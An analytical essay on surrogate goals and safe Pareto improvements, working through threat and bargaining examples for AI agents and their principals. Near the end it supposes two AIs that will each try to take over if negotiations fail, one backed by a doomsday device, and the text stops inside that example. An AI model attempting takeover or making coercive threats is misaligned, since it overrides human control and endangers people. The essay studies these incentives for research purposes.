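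Lohse and Nyga (2025) compared attacks by two jihadist groups in West Africa between 2017 and 2023, looking at the 90 days after a ransom. According to Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?*, which summarises their results, attacks became more frequent or more intense after two payments to one of the groups, JNIM. If ransoms help fund attacks, that is a reason to refuse them even if refusing doesn't deter kidnappers. The finding doesn't show whether the payments led to more kidnappings.

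*Ransom Kidnapping*, by Vannini, Detotto and Mccannon, concludes that limiting a family's ability to pay makes criminal kidnapping less frequent, but may lead to longer captivity and more deaths. Jenkins is more sceptical, and sees little apparent effect when Italy and Colombia banned ransom payments.

Britain is about to try something similar against ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data until the victim pays. Ministers announced on 3 December that they would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). They expect criminals to lose interest in victims who cannot pay. But the government won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators, and Martin (2026) points out in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*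 that attackers may not be able to tell who is on it. Experts have also questioned whether banning only some victims from paying would change whom criminals attack, since they mostly attack opportunistically. A hospital barred from paying could then be in the same position as the one agent in ten that refuses.

### Combining the two, and choosing between them

Bob's agent could both refuse threats and have a surrogate goal. Refusal would reduce the number of threats, and the surrogate goal would make some of the remaining ones harmless. But the combination may protect Bob less than one would hope. The people most likely to threaten an agent that never gives in are those who have misjudged it or who committed to a threat before they knew its policy, and they may not know about its surrogate goal either.

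The two views conflict over how often the agent should give in to surrogate threats. If it refuses them but still gives in to ordinary threats, Alice goes back to advertisements. If it refuses both equally often, she has no reason to go back, but she loses her $27 and may want to punish the policy. Baumann's threatener-neutral version avoids this by letting her keep the $27, which a defender of refusal wants to take away.

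Which policy is better for Bob depends on how many threats refusal prevents and how much harm the others do. These are his average losses per threat, if Alice always follows through on half of the refusals:

| | Advertisements would cost Bob $200 | Advertisements would cost Bob $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in to 70% of threats | $72 | $3,042 |
| Same agent, with a surrogate goal that works | $42 | $42 |
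| Agent refuses every threat | $100 | $10,000 |

In the first column, refusing every threat beats the agent's original policy if it prevents more than 28% of threats, and beats the surrogate goal if it prevents more than 58%. The largest estimate from Brandt and colleagues, 87% more kidnappings after successful negotiations, would correspond to about 47% fewer under refusal, which would make refusal better than the original policy but worse than a surrogate goal. Kidnappings are an imperfect guide, because a rival who could read the agent's code would have less reason than a kidnapper to doubt that it would refuse. In the second column, refusal has to prevent more than 99.5% of threats to beat a surrogate goal that works.

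## Whether threateners would aim at the surrogate goal

The $42 in that comparison is what Bob loses if Alice threatens to burn her money. She can still threaten him with advertisements, and if she does, his surrogate goal saves him nothing. She will make whichever threat she expects to earn more from, so Bob needs her to expect at least as much from threatening to burn money as from threatening advertisements.

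### What each threat costs the threatener

The example has assumed so far that carrying out either threat would cost Alice $100, but the price of the advertisements may not be their full cost to her. If they also won her $30 worth of Bob's customers, their net cost would be $70, and she would rather threaten to run them than to burn $100. If instead Bob could sue over them, at an expected cost to her of $20, they would cost her $120 and burning money would be cheaper. The advertisements could also hurt her reputation, since customers may avoid a firm that smears its competitors.

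The law can also affect which goal a threatener targets. Baumann notes that death threats are illegal, which may make threatening to build a platinum sphere more attractive. Some people who would never have threatened to kill the woman in his example might then threaten her with the sphere. He calls such a surrogate threatener-friendly. She would hand over money more often, and extortionists would gain resources.

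If a surrogate goal is threatener-hostile, meaning that it leaves threateners worse off, they may punish the target for adopting it, as they might punish a policy of refusing to give in, or they may ignore it. Baumann therefore wanted surrogate goals to be as close as possible to threatener-neutral, leaving threateners neither better nor worse off. Bob still has to make his surrogate goal slightly better for Alice than neutral, so that she has a reason to target it instead of his original goal.

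Some effects of carrying out a threat are hard to reproduce with a surrogate. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (Baumann, 2018) gives the example of a fighter who claims to mind a light tap on the chest more than a punch in the face. A punch might knock him out and stop him from fighting back, but a tap won't. Similarly, the advertisements might leave Bob too short of cash to resist Alice's next demand, which would give her another reason to prefer them to the surrogate.

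### A premium of 10%

Clifton illustrates the threatener's incentive with a simple game. The threatener gets 5 if the target gives in to an ordinary threat and loses 2 if the target refuses. With a surrogate threat, the threatener still gets 5 if the target gives in, but loses only 1.9 if the target refuses. The surrogate threat is never worse for the threatener and is better whenever the target refuses, so a rational threatener has no reason to threaten the real goal. This assumes that the target gives in to both threats equally often, and that the threatener knows it.

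In terms of concession equivalence, the cost ratio *α* between the ordinary threat and the surrogate is 2/1.9 here, or about 1.05. Suppose Bob chooses a ratio of 1.1. Alice then gets as much from threatening to burn about $91 as from threatening to spend $100 on advertisements. With the earlier figures, where the agent gives in 70% of the time and Alice carries out 15% of her threats, the averages per threat are:

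| | $100 of advertisements | $91 burnt |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's gain from concessions | $42.00 | $42.00 |
| Alice's spending on executed threats | $15.00 | $13.64 |
| **Alice's profit** | **$27.00** | **$28.36** |
| **Bob's loss** | **$72.00** | **$42.00** |

Alice makes $1.36 more per threat by choosing the surrogate. She would otherwise have wasted this money, so it costs Bob nothing on that threat, but it makes threats worthwhile for a few more rivals. An advertising threat pays only for a rival who values Bob's market at more than $21.43, while the premium lowers that threshold to $19.48 for a surrogate threat. If rivals' valuations range evenly from $0 to $100, the number who make threats rises by about 2.5%. Bob's average loss per rival rises from $33.00 to $33.82, still much less than the $56.57 he would lose without a surrogate goal.

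DiGiovanni notes that threateners may also demand very slightly more. Alice could burn the full $100, which the agent would treat like $110 of advertising, and ask for a larger concession.

The premiums can also accumulate. As Clifton points out, an agent may adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, and each new one has to be more attractive to threaten than the last. If each adds a 10% premium, by the seventh surrogate Alice can get the effect of $100 of advertising by threatening to burn $51.

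### Costs that only the threatener knows

A 10% premium works if Bob knows what the advertisements would really cost Alice, but he may not know that they would bring her $30 in sales. Baumann modelled this problem in his 2019 note on private information.

In his model, the target can give up something worth *R* or refuse. If the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat. If she carries out a default threat, the target loses *T* and she gets a payoff of θ<sub>O</sub>. If she carries out a surrogate threat, the target loses nothing and she gets θ<sub>S</sub>. θ<sub>O</sub> and θ<sub>S</sub> will usually be negative, but they can be positive if, for example, following through earns her a valuable reputation. Only the threatener knows these payoffs, and she chooses the surrogate if θ<sub>S</sub> is higher than θ<sub>O</sub>.

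If *p* is the probability that she carries out the threat, the surrogate saves the target an average of *p* × *T* × P(θ<sub>S</sub> > θ<sub>O</sub>).

The surrogate also weakens the target's bargaining position, because a threatener who loses less by following through can hold out for more. Baumann estimates this effect using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains from a deal. The average extra concession is *k* × E[(θ<sub>S</sub> − θ<sub>O</sub>)<sup>+</sup>]/2, where *k* measures the threat's credibility from 0 to 1, E means the average, and the plus sign means negative differences count as zero. Baumann writes *α* for *k*, but this *α* is unrelated to the cost ratio above.

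In his example, both payoffs follow bell curves with the same spread, and the surrogate's curve can sit higher than the other. To put this in dollars, suppose each payoff has a standard deviation of $20, the advertisements would cost Bob $200, *p* is 15% and *k* is 0.5. The results depend on how much better the surrogate is for threateners on average:

| Surrogate's average advantage | Chance the threatener chooses it | Saved on executed threats | Extra concessions | Bob's net gain |
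|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $15.00 | $2.82 | $12.18 |
| $20 | 76% | $22.81 | $6.00 | $16.81 |
| $40 | 92% | $27.64 | $10.25 | $17.39 |
| $60 | 98% | $29.49 | $15.04 | $14.45 |

Bob does best with an average advantage of a little over $30, which leaves more than a tenth of threats aimed at his business. Baumann's main result is that a target cannot make redirection very likely while keeping the bargaining loss arbitrarily small. A larger advantage is worthwhile if the threatened harm is large. If the advertisements would cost Bob $20,000, raising the advantage from $40 to $60 saves him another $185 per threat and costs him about $5.

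Baumann warns that in some cases no surrogate may be worth adopting. With his bell curves, some surrogate always helps a little, since one that few threateners prefer also loses little through concessions, but the benefit may be too small to matter. The estimate of the bargaining loss is rough because Nash's standard assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs.

### Uncertainty that both sides share

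The threatener may also be unsure how well each threat would work. In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, Baumann (2019) uses two random variables, *X*<sub>i</sub> and *X*<sub>s</sub>, for the threatener's estimates of how vulnerable the original and surrogate goals are to threats. Vulnerability could depend on how much the target cares about the goal, how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat and whether others would punish it. A function *U* gives the threatener's payoff from threatening a goal with a given vulnerability. She threatens the surrogate goal if E[*U*(*X*<sub>s</sub>)] is greater than E[*U*(*X*<sub>i</sub>)]. In this model, both sides know how uncertain the estimates are.

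If a threatener's payoff rises linearly with the target's vulnerability, she only needs to compare how vulnerable she expects each target to be on average. A risk-seeking threatener may even prefer the surrogate because it is less familiar. But a cautious threatener will aim at the surrogate only if she expects it to be more vulnerable on average, sometimes much more.

One of Baumann's examples uses *U*(*x*) = 1 − 1/*x*. A threatener with this function does very badly if the target is almost invulnerable, and gains little from vulnerability beyond a certain point. Baumann also assumes that the logarithm of vulnerability follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The threatener then prefers the surrogate if *μ*<sub>s</sub> − *σ*<sub>s</sub>²/2 is greater than *μ*<sub>i</sub> − *σ*<sub>i</sub>²/2.

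Suppose everyone knows that the original goal has a vulnerability of exactly 1, which makes *μ*<sub>i</sub> and *σ*<sub>i</sub> zero. If *σ*<sub>s</sub> is 1, then *μ*<sub>s</sub> has to be above 0.5, which means the surrogate's average vulnerability has to be above 2.72. If *σ*<sub>s</sub> is only 0.5, an average just above 1.28 is enough.

Bob could therefore make much smaller concessions if his agent were easier to understand. Baumann suspected that targets would have more control over the average than over the spread, so they would have to make up for uncertainty with larger concessions. He also said it was unclear whether real threateners' payoffs create such severe trade-offs.

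### Whether the threatener believes in the goal

Even a surrogate goal with the right costs fails if Alice thinks it is fake, and she has reason to suspect it is. If Bob could fool her, she would threaten to burn money, his agent would refuse every time, and he would lose nothing. With a real surrogate goal, he loses $42 per threat.

A premium can compensate Alice for some doubt. Suppose she thinks there is a certain chance that the goal is fake, in which case the agent would refuse every surrogate threat. If she follows through on half of all refusals as before, the ratio needed to make her choose the surrogate rises quickly:

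| Chance that the goal is fake | Most she would risk burning in place of $100 of advertising | Ratio *α* needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $90 | 1.11 |
| 5% | $77 | 1.30 |
| 10% | $58 | 1.71 |
| 20% | $30 | 3.33 |

A 10% premium makes up for a doubt of slightly less than 2%. If she thinks the chance is above 36%, no premium is enough, because she would expect to gain less from a surrogate threat than from an ordinary one even if the surrogate threat involved no loss to her.

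If the surrogate goal is real but Alice hasn't heard of it or doesn't believe in it, she threatens advertisements. Baumann points out that this is no worse for the target than having no surrogate goal, because the agent still cares about the original goal and responds as it would have before.

The obvious remedy is to tell people about the surrogate goal. But an agent that already has the goal has a reason to keep it secret, since disclosing it could attract threats. Baumann therefore thought it would be easier to announce the goal before adopting it.

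An announcement still needs supporting evidence, and one of the main ways to learn what someone values is to watch what they do. People take care to avoid death, so a death threat is easy to take seriously. An agent that spent Bob's money on stopping people from burning banknotes would be convincing in the same way, but Bob doesn't want that. A dormant surrogate goal avoids this waste, but it doesn't show in the agent's ordinary behaviour. Bob could let his agent spend a little on the surrogate goal as a signal, though this would waste some money.

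Inspection could avoid this trade-off. Baumann suggested that threateners might one day run faithful simulations of an AI system to check its goals. Clifton mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing anything else. An agent might use one to show that it has a surrogate goal without showing how it would respond to a particular threat, but Alice would still have to judge how often the agent gives in.

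According to *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), convincing others that a delegate follows altered payoffs seems to require a lot of transparency about how the delegate makes decisions. The paper instead studies commitments that others can verify afterwards. In its example, the players choose token actions in a game that turns each original payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2. They can play this game themselves without changing what they care about, so nobody has to inspect a delegate's goals. But the players have to move to the new game, whereas Bob can adopt a surrogate goal without Alice's agreement.

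A successful inspection also shows only what the agent is like at the time. If Bob can retrain it next week, Alice may not want to rely on what she saw today. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) lists as an open research question under what conditions surrogate goals are credible and stay credible for a long time, especially while humans remain involved in the decisions.

### Giving in less often to ordinary threats

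Bob could also make the ordinary threat less effective and leave the surrogate threat unchanged, an option Oesterheld and colleagues mention. Suppose his agent still gives in to 70% of threats to burn $100, but to only 50% of threats to spend $100 on advertisements. Alice's average profit from threatening advertisements falls from $27 to $5. If she knows this, she will choose the surrogate unless she thinks it is more than about 29% likely to be fake. She would also choose it if the advertisements brought her $30 in sales. Bob can therefore redirect a sceptical threatener, or one with hidden reasons to prefer advertisements, without making surrogate threats more profitable.

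A surrogate goal can increase Bob's losses if the threatener doesn't notice it. If Alice threatens advertisements anyway, his average loss is $80, compared with $72 if he had left his agent unchanged. If the advertisements would cost him $20,000, his average loss rises from $3,042 to $5,030. A surrogate goal that leaves the agent's responses to ordinary threats unchanged avoids this extra loss.

A smaller reduction is less dangerous. If the agent gives in to 68% of advertising threats, Alice does better by targeting the surrogate until her doubt reaches nearly 3%, slightly more than the 10% premium covers. If she overlooks the reduction, Bob loses an extra 80 cents at the lower stakes and about $200 at the higher ones. The right reduction therefore depends on how many threateners will notice it and how much harm the others could do.

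### Several principals

Like the relatives in Baumann's example, principals with overlapping interests have to coordinate their surrogates. Suppose Bob and two neighbours run shops on the same street, and Alice could hurt all three with a $100 campaign against the street. If each shop's agent has a different surrogate goal, Alice might have to spend $300 to carry out three surrogate threats, so the campaign is a cheaper way to pressure all of them.

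A shared surrogate solves this problem, because a threat to burn one $100 note then puts pressure on all three shops. People with unrelated interests need different surrogates, and Baumann suggested using long random numbers to keep the surrogates distinct. Choosing the same surrogate without communicating is harder and may require an option that stands out to everyone.

Even if the shopkeepers agreed on a surrogate, Bob might secretly choose a different one that few others shared. Threats to burn money would then pressure only his neighbours. But once Alice noticed, she could return to the advertising campaign, which still threatens all three shops. Bob's departure could then expose his neighbours to the harm that the shared surrogate was meant to prevent. Baumann also thought a common surrogate might have an advantage, because the people who share it might be powerful enough to prohibit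 threats against it.

An ordinary threat may also affect a third party who has no surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a simple surrogate threat could leave this person unaffected. Suppose Bob's landlord would lose rent if Alice's advertisements ruined Bob's business. The landlord might press Bob to give in, making advertisements a stronger threat, or retaliate against Alice, making them riskier for her. Bob would have to account for these reactions when choosing how his agent responds to burnt money.

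Threateners may not examine each target closely enough to learn its surrogate goal. Baumann argued in 2018 that an attacker expects a punch in the face to work because people in general dislike it, without studying the particular person. A surrogate goal that only Bob's agent has would be easy to overlook or dismiss. A large part of the population might therefore have to adopt the surrogate goal before threateners took it seriously. Baumann thought this could help explain why surrogate goals are rare in practice.

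## Whether lower stakes make parties bargain harder

Alice will switch to threatening to burn her own money only if she expects Bob's agent to keep giving in to 70% of her threats. But Bob has a reason to want his agent to stop giving in, because he loses nothing if it refuses and she burns her money.

The agent does not share this reason, because it minds the burning as much as the advertisements. But Bob chose the agent, and he may have picked a stubborn one because he knew that its refusals would no longer hurt him. Economists call this moral hazard. Someone protected against a loss has less reason to avoid it, as when a driver with full insurance parks on a rougher street. DiGiovanni makes the same comparison for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) in general. An SPI may leave the parties' demands unchanged, but they may have set those demands higher because they expected the SPI to soften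 any conflict.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's guarantee is about how the same delegates would play the old game and the new one, so it does not hold if Aliceland appoints a tougher commission because war is no longer possible.

Sceptics think the main weakness of SPIs is that the guarantee holds in full only if everyone bargains as though the protection did not exist. That would be the case if both sides had already sent out delegates they could no longer recall or instruct, and a fairy nobody had heard of then offered a contract that made any fight harmless. Both sides could safely sign. But if people know about the fairy beforehand, they can take her into account when they choose their delegates.

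### The caravan and the bandits

A simple game shows what can go wrong. A merchant's caravan carries goods worth 10, and bandits can either demand a share or leave it alone and forage. Each side spends 1 on food, but bandits who forage spend nothing. If the caravan gives in to armed bandits, the commotion ruins goods worth 2 and the two sides split the other 8, so each ends up with 3 after paying for food. If it resists, the fight destroys all the goods and injures both sides, leaving each with −2.

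In one equilibrium, the bandits make a demand and the caravan surrenders. In others, the caravan would resist a demand at least 60% of the time and the bandits stay away, but suppose the bandits do make demands.

Under an SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan treats them as if they had weapons. If it gives in, nothing gets trampled and each side ends up with 4. If it resists, the merchant keeps everything and gets 9, while the bandits have paid for their food and get −1. The merchant decides how the caravan should respond, and the bandits decide whether to join the SPI. The merchant's payoff comes first:

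| | Bandits stay armed | Bandits join the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| **Merchant orders the caravan to give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Merchant orders the caravan to resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Joining is better for the bandits whatever the merchant does, since they get −1 rather than −2 if the caravan is told to resist and 4 rather than 3 otherwise. The merchant can work this out, and so orders the caravan to resist and gets 9 instead of 4. The only equilibrium is therefore (9, −1), which leaves the bandits 4 worse off than if nobody had thought of the SPI.

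Within each row, both payoffs rise from left to right, as the SPI is meant to ensure. The bandits still lose because the merchant, now bolder, moves to the other row. Readers who side with the merchant may welcome that, but bandits who see it coming have a reason to keep their weapons, and then the merchant loses the protection too.

The merchant could pay the bandits to accept the new arrangement. Any payment between 4 and 6 would leave both sides with at least the 3 they had originally. But it is unclear who would set the amount or enforce it, and a standing payment could attract more bandits.

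### When the losing side can leave

Suppose the bandits can also give up and become farmers, which is worth 1 to them. A merchant who expects an ambush by unarmed bandits still orders the caravan to resist, so the bandits do better by farming. The merchant then gets 9 and the bandits get 1. This is a good result for the merchant, but the bandits are worse off than before, when they got 3.

The same logic can drive away someone useful. In a variant of the example, rangers replace the bandits, keeping the forest clear of monsters and charging the caravan for it. If the rangers leave, they still get 1 elsewhere, but a caravan that enters the unprotected forest gets −1. The merchant can stay at home and get 0.

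With the SPI available, the merchant would refuse to pay rangers who had agreed to make only harmless threats. The rangers expect this and leave, so the merchant stays at home. The payoffs are 0 and 1, and both sides would have preferred the original payoffs of 3 each.

Mutual withdrawal was already an equilibrium before the SPI, because neither side gains by turning up alone. Paying the armed rangers was also an equilibrium, and a better one. The SPI removes it, because rangers who expect payment would rather join, and a merchant would rather not pay rangers who have joined.

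### Repeated dealings, selection and moving first

These results assume that the two parties meet only once and work everything out in advance. If the same merchant and bandits meet indefinitely and care about their average payoff, many other outcomes are possible. In one, the bandits come unarmed, the caravan gives in, and both get 4 every time. The bandits keep the merchant to this by threatening to bring their weapons back if the caravan ever resists. Both sides then get the full benefit of the SPI, and the bandits never have to carry out their threat.

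Selection among delegates works against this. Suppose many merchants and bands of bandits meet at random, and methods that earn more become more common. Unarmed bandits do better than armed ones against any given caravan, so they spread. Once they are common, caravans that resist do better than caravans that give in, so resistance spreads too. If the bandits can farm instead, they eventually switch to farming.

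This can happen without anyone planning it. A trading house that promotes the caravan leaders who bring home the most goods might end up with leaders who never give in. A company that keeps whichever AI negotiators earn the most could gradually end up with the same kind of negotiator, and a company that resisted this might lose business to rivals that didn't.

If the bandits can visibly commit before the merchant gives any orders, they do best by refusing the SPI, because the merchant then tells the caravan to give in and the bandits get 3 instead of −1. They may refuse even if their choice is only partly visible. Suppose the merchant expects armed bandits and normally tells the caravan to give in. Bandits who secretly join the SPI get 4 if the merchant doesn't notice and −1 if the merchant does, so joining is better than refusing only if the chance of discovery is below one in five.

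Each side may also believe that it is moving first. The merchant hardens the caravan, expecting the bandits to come unarmed. The bandits commit to their weapons, expecting this to make the caravan give in. They then fight a real battle, which leaves both with −2. Without the SPI, the merchant would have had no reason to harden the caravan.

### When conflict becomes cheaper for both sides

In the caravan game only one side becomes bolder. The oil dispute shows what can happen when both do. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, Aliceland and Bobbesia each demand the desert a quarter of the time, and a war gives each of them −3. Suppose some arrangement makes a clash less costly, and compare commissions that keep their old habits with commissions that move to the symmetric equilibrium of the new game:

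| Each country's payoff from a clash | Clashes, old habits | Average payoff, old habits | Clashes, after adjusting | Average payoff, after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 6% | 0.75 | 6% | 0.75 |
| −1 | 6% | 0.88 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0 | 6% | 0.94 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 6% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Any reduction in the harm from a clash helps if the commissions keep their old habits, but if they adjust, a partial reduction can make both countries worse off, because clashes become more frequent faster than they become less harmful. After that adjustment, the countries are better off than before only if a clash is worth more to each of them than the original average of 0.75, and at that point they clash every time.

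This is the worst case for partial protection, and it depends on which equilibrium the commissions play. If Bobbesia always yields to Aliceland, making war less harmful changes nothing until yielding stops being Bobbesia's best reply.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's plan guards against such adjustment by telling the commissions to treat an unarmed clash as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions then have no reason to demand the desert more often, but the parliaments still face the real payoffs, so they have a reason to appoint people who will. If both appoint commissions that always make demands, each country gets 1, so neither falls below its old average unless its commission used to win the desert regularly. Such a country was getting close to 2 and would lose much of that advantage.

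### How much extra pressure Bob could absorb

Unlike the plan for the two countries, Bob's surrogate goal lowers the stakes only for him. Carrying out a threat still costs Alice $100, so she has no new reason to make threats unless Bob adds a premium or she had scruples about harming his business. Threats might still become more common, and the earlier account of costs gives a rough idea of how many more Bob could tolerate.

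He loses an average of $72 per threat without the surrogate goal and $42 with it. Since 72/42 is about 1.71, he comes out ahead unless threats become about 71% more common. In general, the break-even increase is his losses from executed threats divided by his losses from concessions, which here is 30/42.

The figure assumes that every threat moves to the surrogate goal, that the agent still gives in 70% of the time, that Alice still follows through on half of the refusals, and that the demands stay at $60. It changes a great deal if some of these assumptions do:

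| Assumption | Bob's loss per threat without the surrogate goal | Bob's loss per threat with it | Break-even number of threats, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $72 | $42 | 1.71 times |
| The agent gives in to 90% of threats | $64 | $54 | 1.19 times |
| The agent gives in to 50% of threats | $80 | $30 | 2.67 times |
| Only half of the threats move | $72 | $57 | 1.26 times |
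| The advertisements would cost $20,000 | $3,042 | $42 | 72 times |

Larger demands use up the same margin. If the number of threats stayed the same and Bob's agent still gave in as often, Bob would break even when rivals demanded concessions worth about $103 instead of $60. If threats and demands both grew, he would break even at an increase of 31% in each. By comparison, the 10% premium in the earlier example raised the number of threats by about 2.5%.

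Bob would break even at 1.71 times as many threats, but all of his loss would then consist of concessions, and his rivals would take 71% more of his markets. The calculation leaves out the possibility that Bob chooses a tougher agent, which would reduce his concessions but give Alice a reason to go back to advertisements.

### What the target would have to promise

The caravan might try to reassure the bandits by promising to respond to unarmed demands exactly as it responds to armed ones, but it could keep this promise by resisting both. If a share *u* of the bandits come unarmed, resisting both kinds of demand earns the merchant 9*u* − 2(1 − *u*) on average, and giving in to both earns 4*u* + 3(1 − *u*). Resisting is therefore better when *u* is above one half.

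The bandits need a stronger promise. The caravan has to work out how it would have responded if all demands came from armed bandits, and then respond to unarmed bandits the same way. A merchant with a reputation for keeping this promise could do well, since bandits would come unarmed to that merchant's caravans and armed to everyone else's.

This is hard to prove because once unarmed demands are common, merchants hire different guards, choose different routes and train their caravan leaders differently. Nobody can inspect the caravan that would have existed otherwise, and its owner may honestly not know what it would have done.

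The problem is smaller when little happens between adopting the SPI and bargaining. If an AI agent changes its own goals now, it makes all its later decisions with the new goals. A single dispute that has little to do with anything else also leaves less room for adjustment. Suppose two firms sign a contract to pay their lawyers according to altered payoffs, which count a harmless outcome as being as bad as a ruinous trial. The contract forbids any other payment. Even if the lawyers know that the outcome is harmless and their clients beg them never to concede, the lawyers earn the most by bargaining as if they faced a real trial.

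The firms could still hire more aggressive lawyers than they otherwise would have. This may be less likely if each uses its regular lawyer, or if it is hard to predict how aggressive a lawyer will be. A principal who plans years ahead has many more such choices to make. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's example of someone who will hand their resources to an AI in 20 years. Oesterheld thinks it would be a problem if expecting to use surrogate goals changed the decisions this person made in the meantime, such as how to train their AI systems.

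### Participation and foreknowledge independence

DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two tests for whether a party is exploiting an SPI to bargain harder. A party passes the first, participation independence, if it makes the same demands it would have made had the other party not joined. It passes the second, foreknowledge independence, if it makes the same demands it would have made had it known in advance that the other party would not join. Both tests also require that the SPI itself leaves the party's demands unchanged. DiGiovanni presents the definitions as provisional.

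A party can pass the first test and fail the second. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known the counterpart would not take part.

An invented example shows why an agent might do this. Alice and Bob are dividing 100. If Alice demands 50, Bob will certainly agree. She thinks there is a 75% chance that he would also accept a demand for 60. If he refuses, a real conflict would leave each of them with −50, while the SPI would replace it with a mock conflict that leaves each with 30.

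| What Alice expects | Average from demanding 60 | From demanding 50 | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob will join the SPI | 52.5 | 50 | 60 |
| Bob will not join | 32.5 | 50 | 50 |

Alice expects Bob to join, so she commits to 60. Suppose Bob insists on 50. Each gets 30 from a mock conflict if he has joined, and −50 from a real one if he hasn't. Alice demands 60 either way, so she satisfies participation independence, and Bob is right to prefer joining. But each would have got 50 if nobody had thought of the SPI.

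The merchant in the caravan game is in the same position. The merchant orders the caravan to resist whether or not the bandits join, so joining can only help the bandits. But if the merchant had known that the bandits would come armed, the order would have been to give in. Participation independence gives the other party a reason to join, but it doesn't ensure that the other party ends up better off than in a world without SPIs.

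Foreknowledge independence is a stronger condition and is harder to justify. DiGiovanni admits that the precise argument for it is unclear, although some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that the SPI cannot backfire against parties who refuse to use it. In the example, if Bob has not joined, Alice's extra 10 turns a peaceful division into a real conflict.

The same could happen to Bob's business. Suppose he relies on the surrogate goal and chooses an agent that gives in to only 40% of threats of either kind. A rival who overlooks the surrogate goal, and doesn't realise how stubborn the agent is, threatens him with advertisements. Bob's average loss is $84, compared with $72 with his original agent. If the advertisements would cost him $20,000, his average loss is $6,024, compared with $3,042 with his original agent.

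In the program games that DiGiovanni and colleagues study, participation independence takes almost no extra effort to achieve. The players submit their programs simultaneously, so neither can adjust its demands to the other's choice, and a renegotiation program makes its usual demands before it looks for a better outcome. Foreknowledge independence may require developers to plan more carefully, since it rules out changes made merely because they expect others to join.

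### Why the order of commitments matters

In the example, Alice set the demand herself, knowing that a mock conflict would leave her with 30. Suppose she first builds an agent that dislikes a mock conflict as much as a real one, and lets it set the demand. The agent values both at −50, so it expects 32.5 from demanding 60 and demands 50 instead, even if it is sure that Bob will join.

An agent that already has the surrogate goal cares about threats against that goal, so it has no reason to demand more just because those threats don't harm its principal. A principal who sets the demands before the agent has that goal doesn't share this concern. For this reason Oesterheld, in a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, thinks the surrogate goal should be in place before anyone considers further commitments.

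Baumann recommended the same order for another reason, to protect the agent from punishment while it decides whether to refuse threats. In both cases the principal has to leave the decision to the agent. If Bob keeps the right to set a minimum rate of refusal, the agent's dislike of burnt money no longer determines how it bargains.

It is less clear how much else Bob has to hand over. The agent's training, its attitude to risk and its estimates of how often rivals bluff all affect how it bargains, and someone has to settle at least some of these before the agent exists. DiGiovanni lists which decisions to defer as an open research problem. If surrogate goals work only when they come before every other bargaining commitment, an AI developer who makes another commitment first, even a sensible one, could remove other parties' reason to cooperate.

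This order may also make the promise easier to verify. A principal could show that its agent has a surrogate goal and full control of the bargaining, instead of proving what the agent would have demanded in different circumstances. DiGiovanni suggests this but does not claim to have established it. Bob's rivals would still have to check that he had not picked an unusually stubborn agent.

### Limiting what the other side can gain

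Another approach is to make the fallback after a clash unattractive enough that nobody bargains harder to reach it. DiGiovanni and colleagues recommend a version in which a party offers only fallbacks that leave the other side no better off than if it had conceded everything.

If Alice and Bob follow this rule, a failed negotiation leaves each of them with 0 instead of 30. Alice then expects 45 from demanding 60, so she goes back to demanding 50. The rule doesn't remove the temptation completely. With no SPI, she would demand 60 only if she were more than 91% sure that Bob would accept. A fallback of 0 lowers that threshold to 83%, and a fallback of 30 lowers it to 67%. In the oil dispute, a clash worth 0 is just as good for a country as yielding, and in that case two countries that fully adjusted always clashed and got nothing.

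The other side could also respond to the offer itself. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each player is certain nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Under this assumption, if two programs fail to agree on a fallback, each treats the other as it would have treated a program that made the same demands without offering to renegotiate. The researchers consider it implausible that players would do otherwise, since the offer doesn't change a program's demands.

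Lukas Finnveden found a gap in the argument for the more elaborate programs, which propose sets of fallbacks. As *Update for readers* explains, if Alice's program offers the minimum fallback unconditionally, Bob may do better by accepting fewer of her other proposals, because he has less to lose if they fail to agree on one. The note suggests making Alice's offer conditional on Bob not treating her worse for making it. It calls this repair promising but expresses little confidence that it works.

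A conditional offer protects Alice only if Bob reads its terms. DiGiovanni warns that agents may avoid using detailed information about each other because they fear others could exploit it. Bob's agent might then check only whether Alice's agent uses SPIs, and bargain harder against every agent that does.

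## Whether each party would choose to take part

An SPI leaves every party at least as well off as before if they all adopt it, but each party decides for itself and will stay out if it expects to lose by joining. For example, if some agents bargain harder against anyone who uses SPIs, other agents may prefer not to use them.

DiGiovanni describes three ways this could happen. A counterpart that has also joined may raise its demands, as the merchant did in the caravan game. A counterpart may stay out and press harder on an agent it knows wants to avoid conflict. Or all the parties may want an SPI but each insist on a different one, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the SPI selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues looked for a way of bargaining that each agent would choose despite these problems.

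### A program that renegotiates

Their answer is a renegotiation program, which bargains as its owner originally intended and looks for something better only if that would end badly. It contains a default program, which is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted, and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with ones that are at least as good for everyone. When it meets another program, it goes through these steps:

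1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default program against it and stop.
2. If it is, work out what would happen if the two default programs played each other.
3. Apply both programs' replacement rules to that outcome.
4. If the rules give the same result, play one's own part in it.
5. If they give different results, do what the default program would have done against the other default program.

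In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs, A and B, are negotiating over the values of a superintelligent successor, and each will try to take over if the talks fail. They submit their programs simultaneously to a central server. A's default program demands a 50% share whatever happens. B's default program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off.

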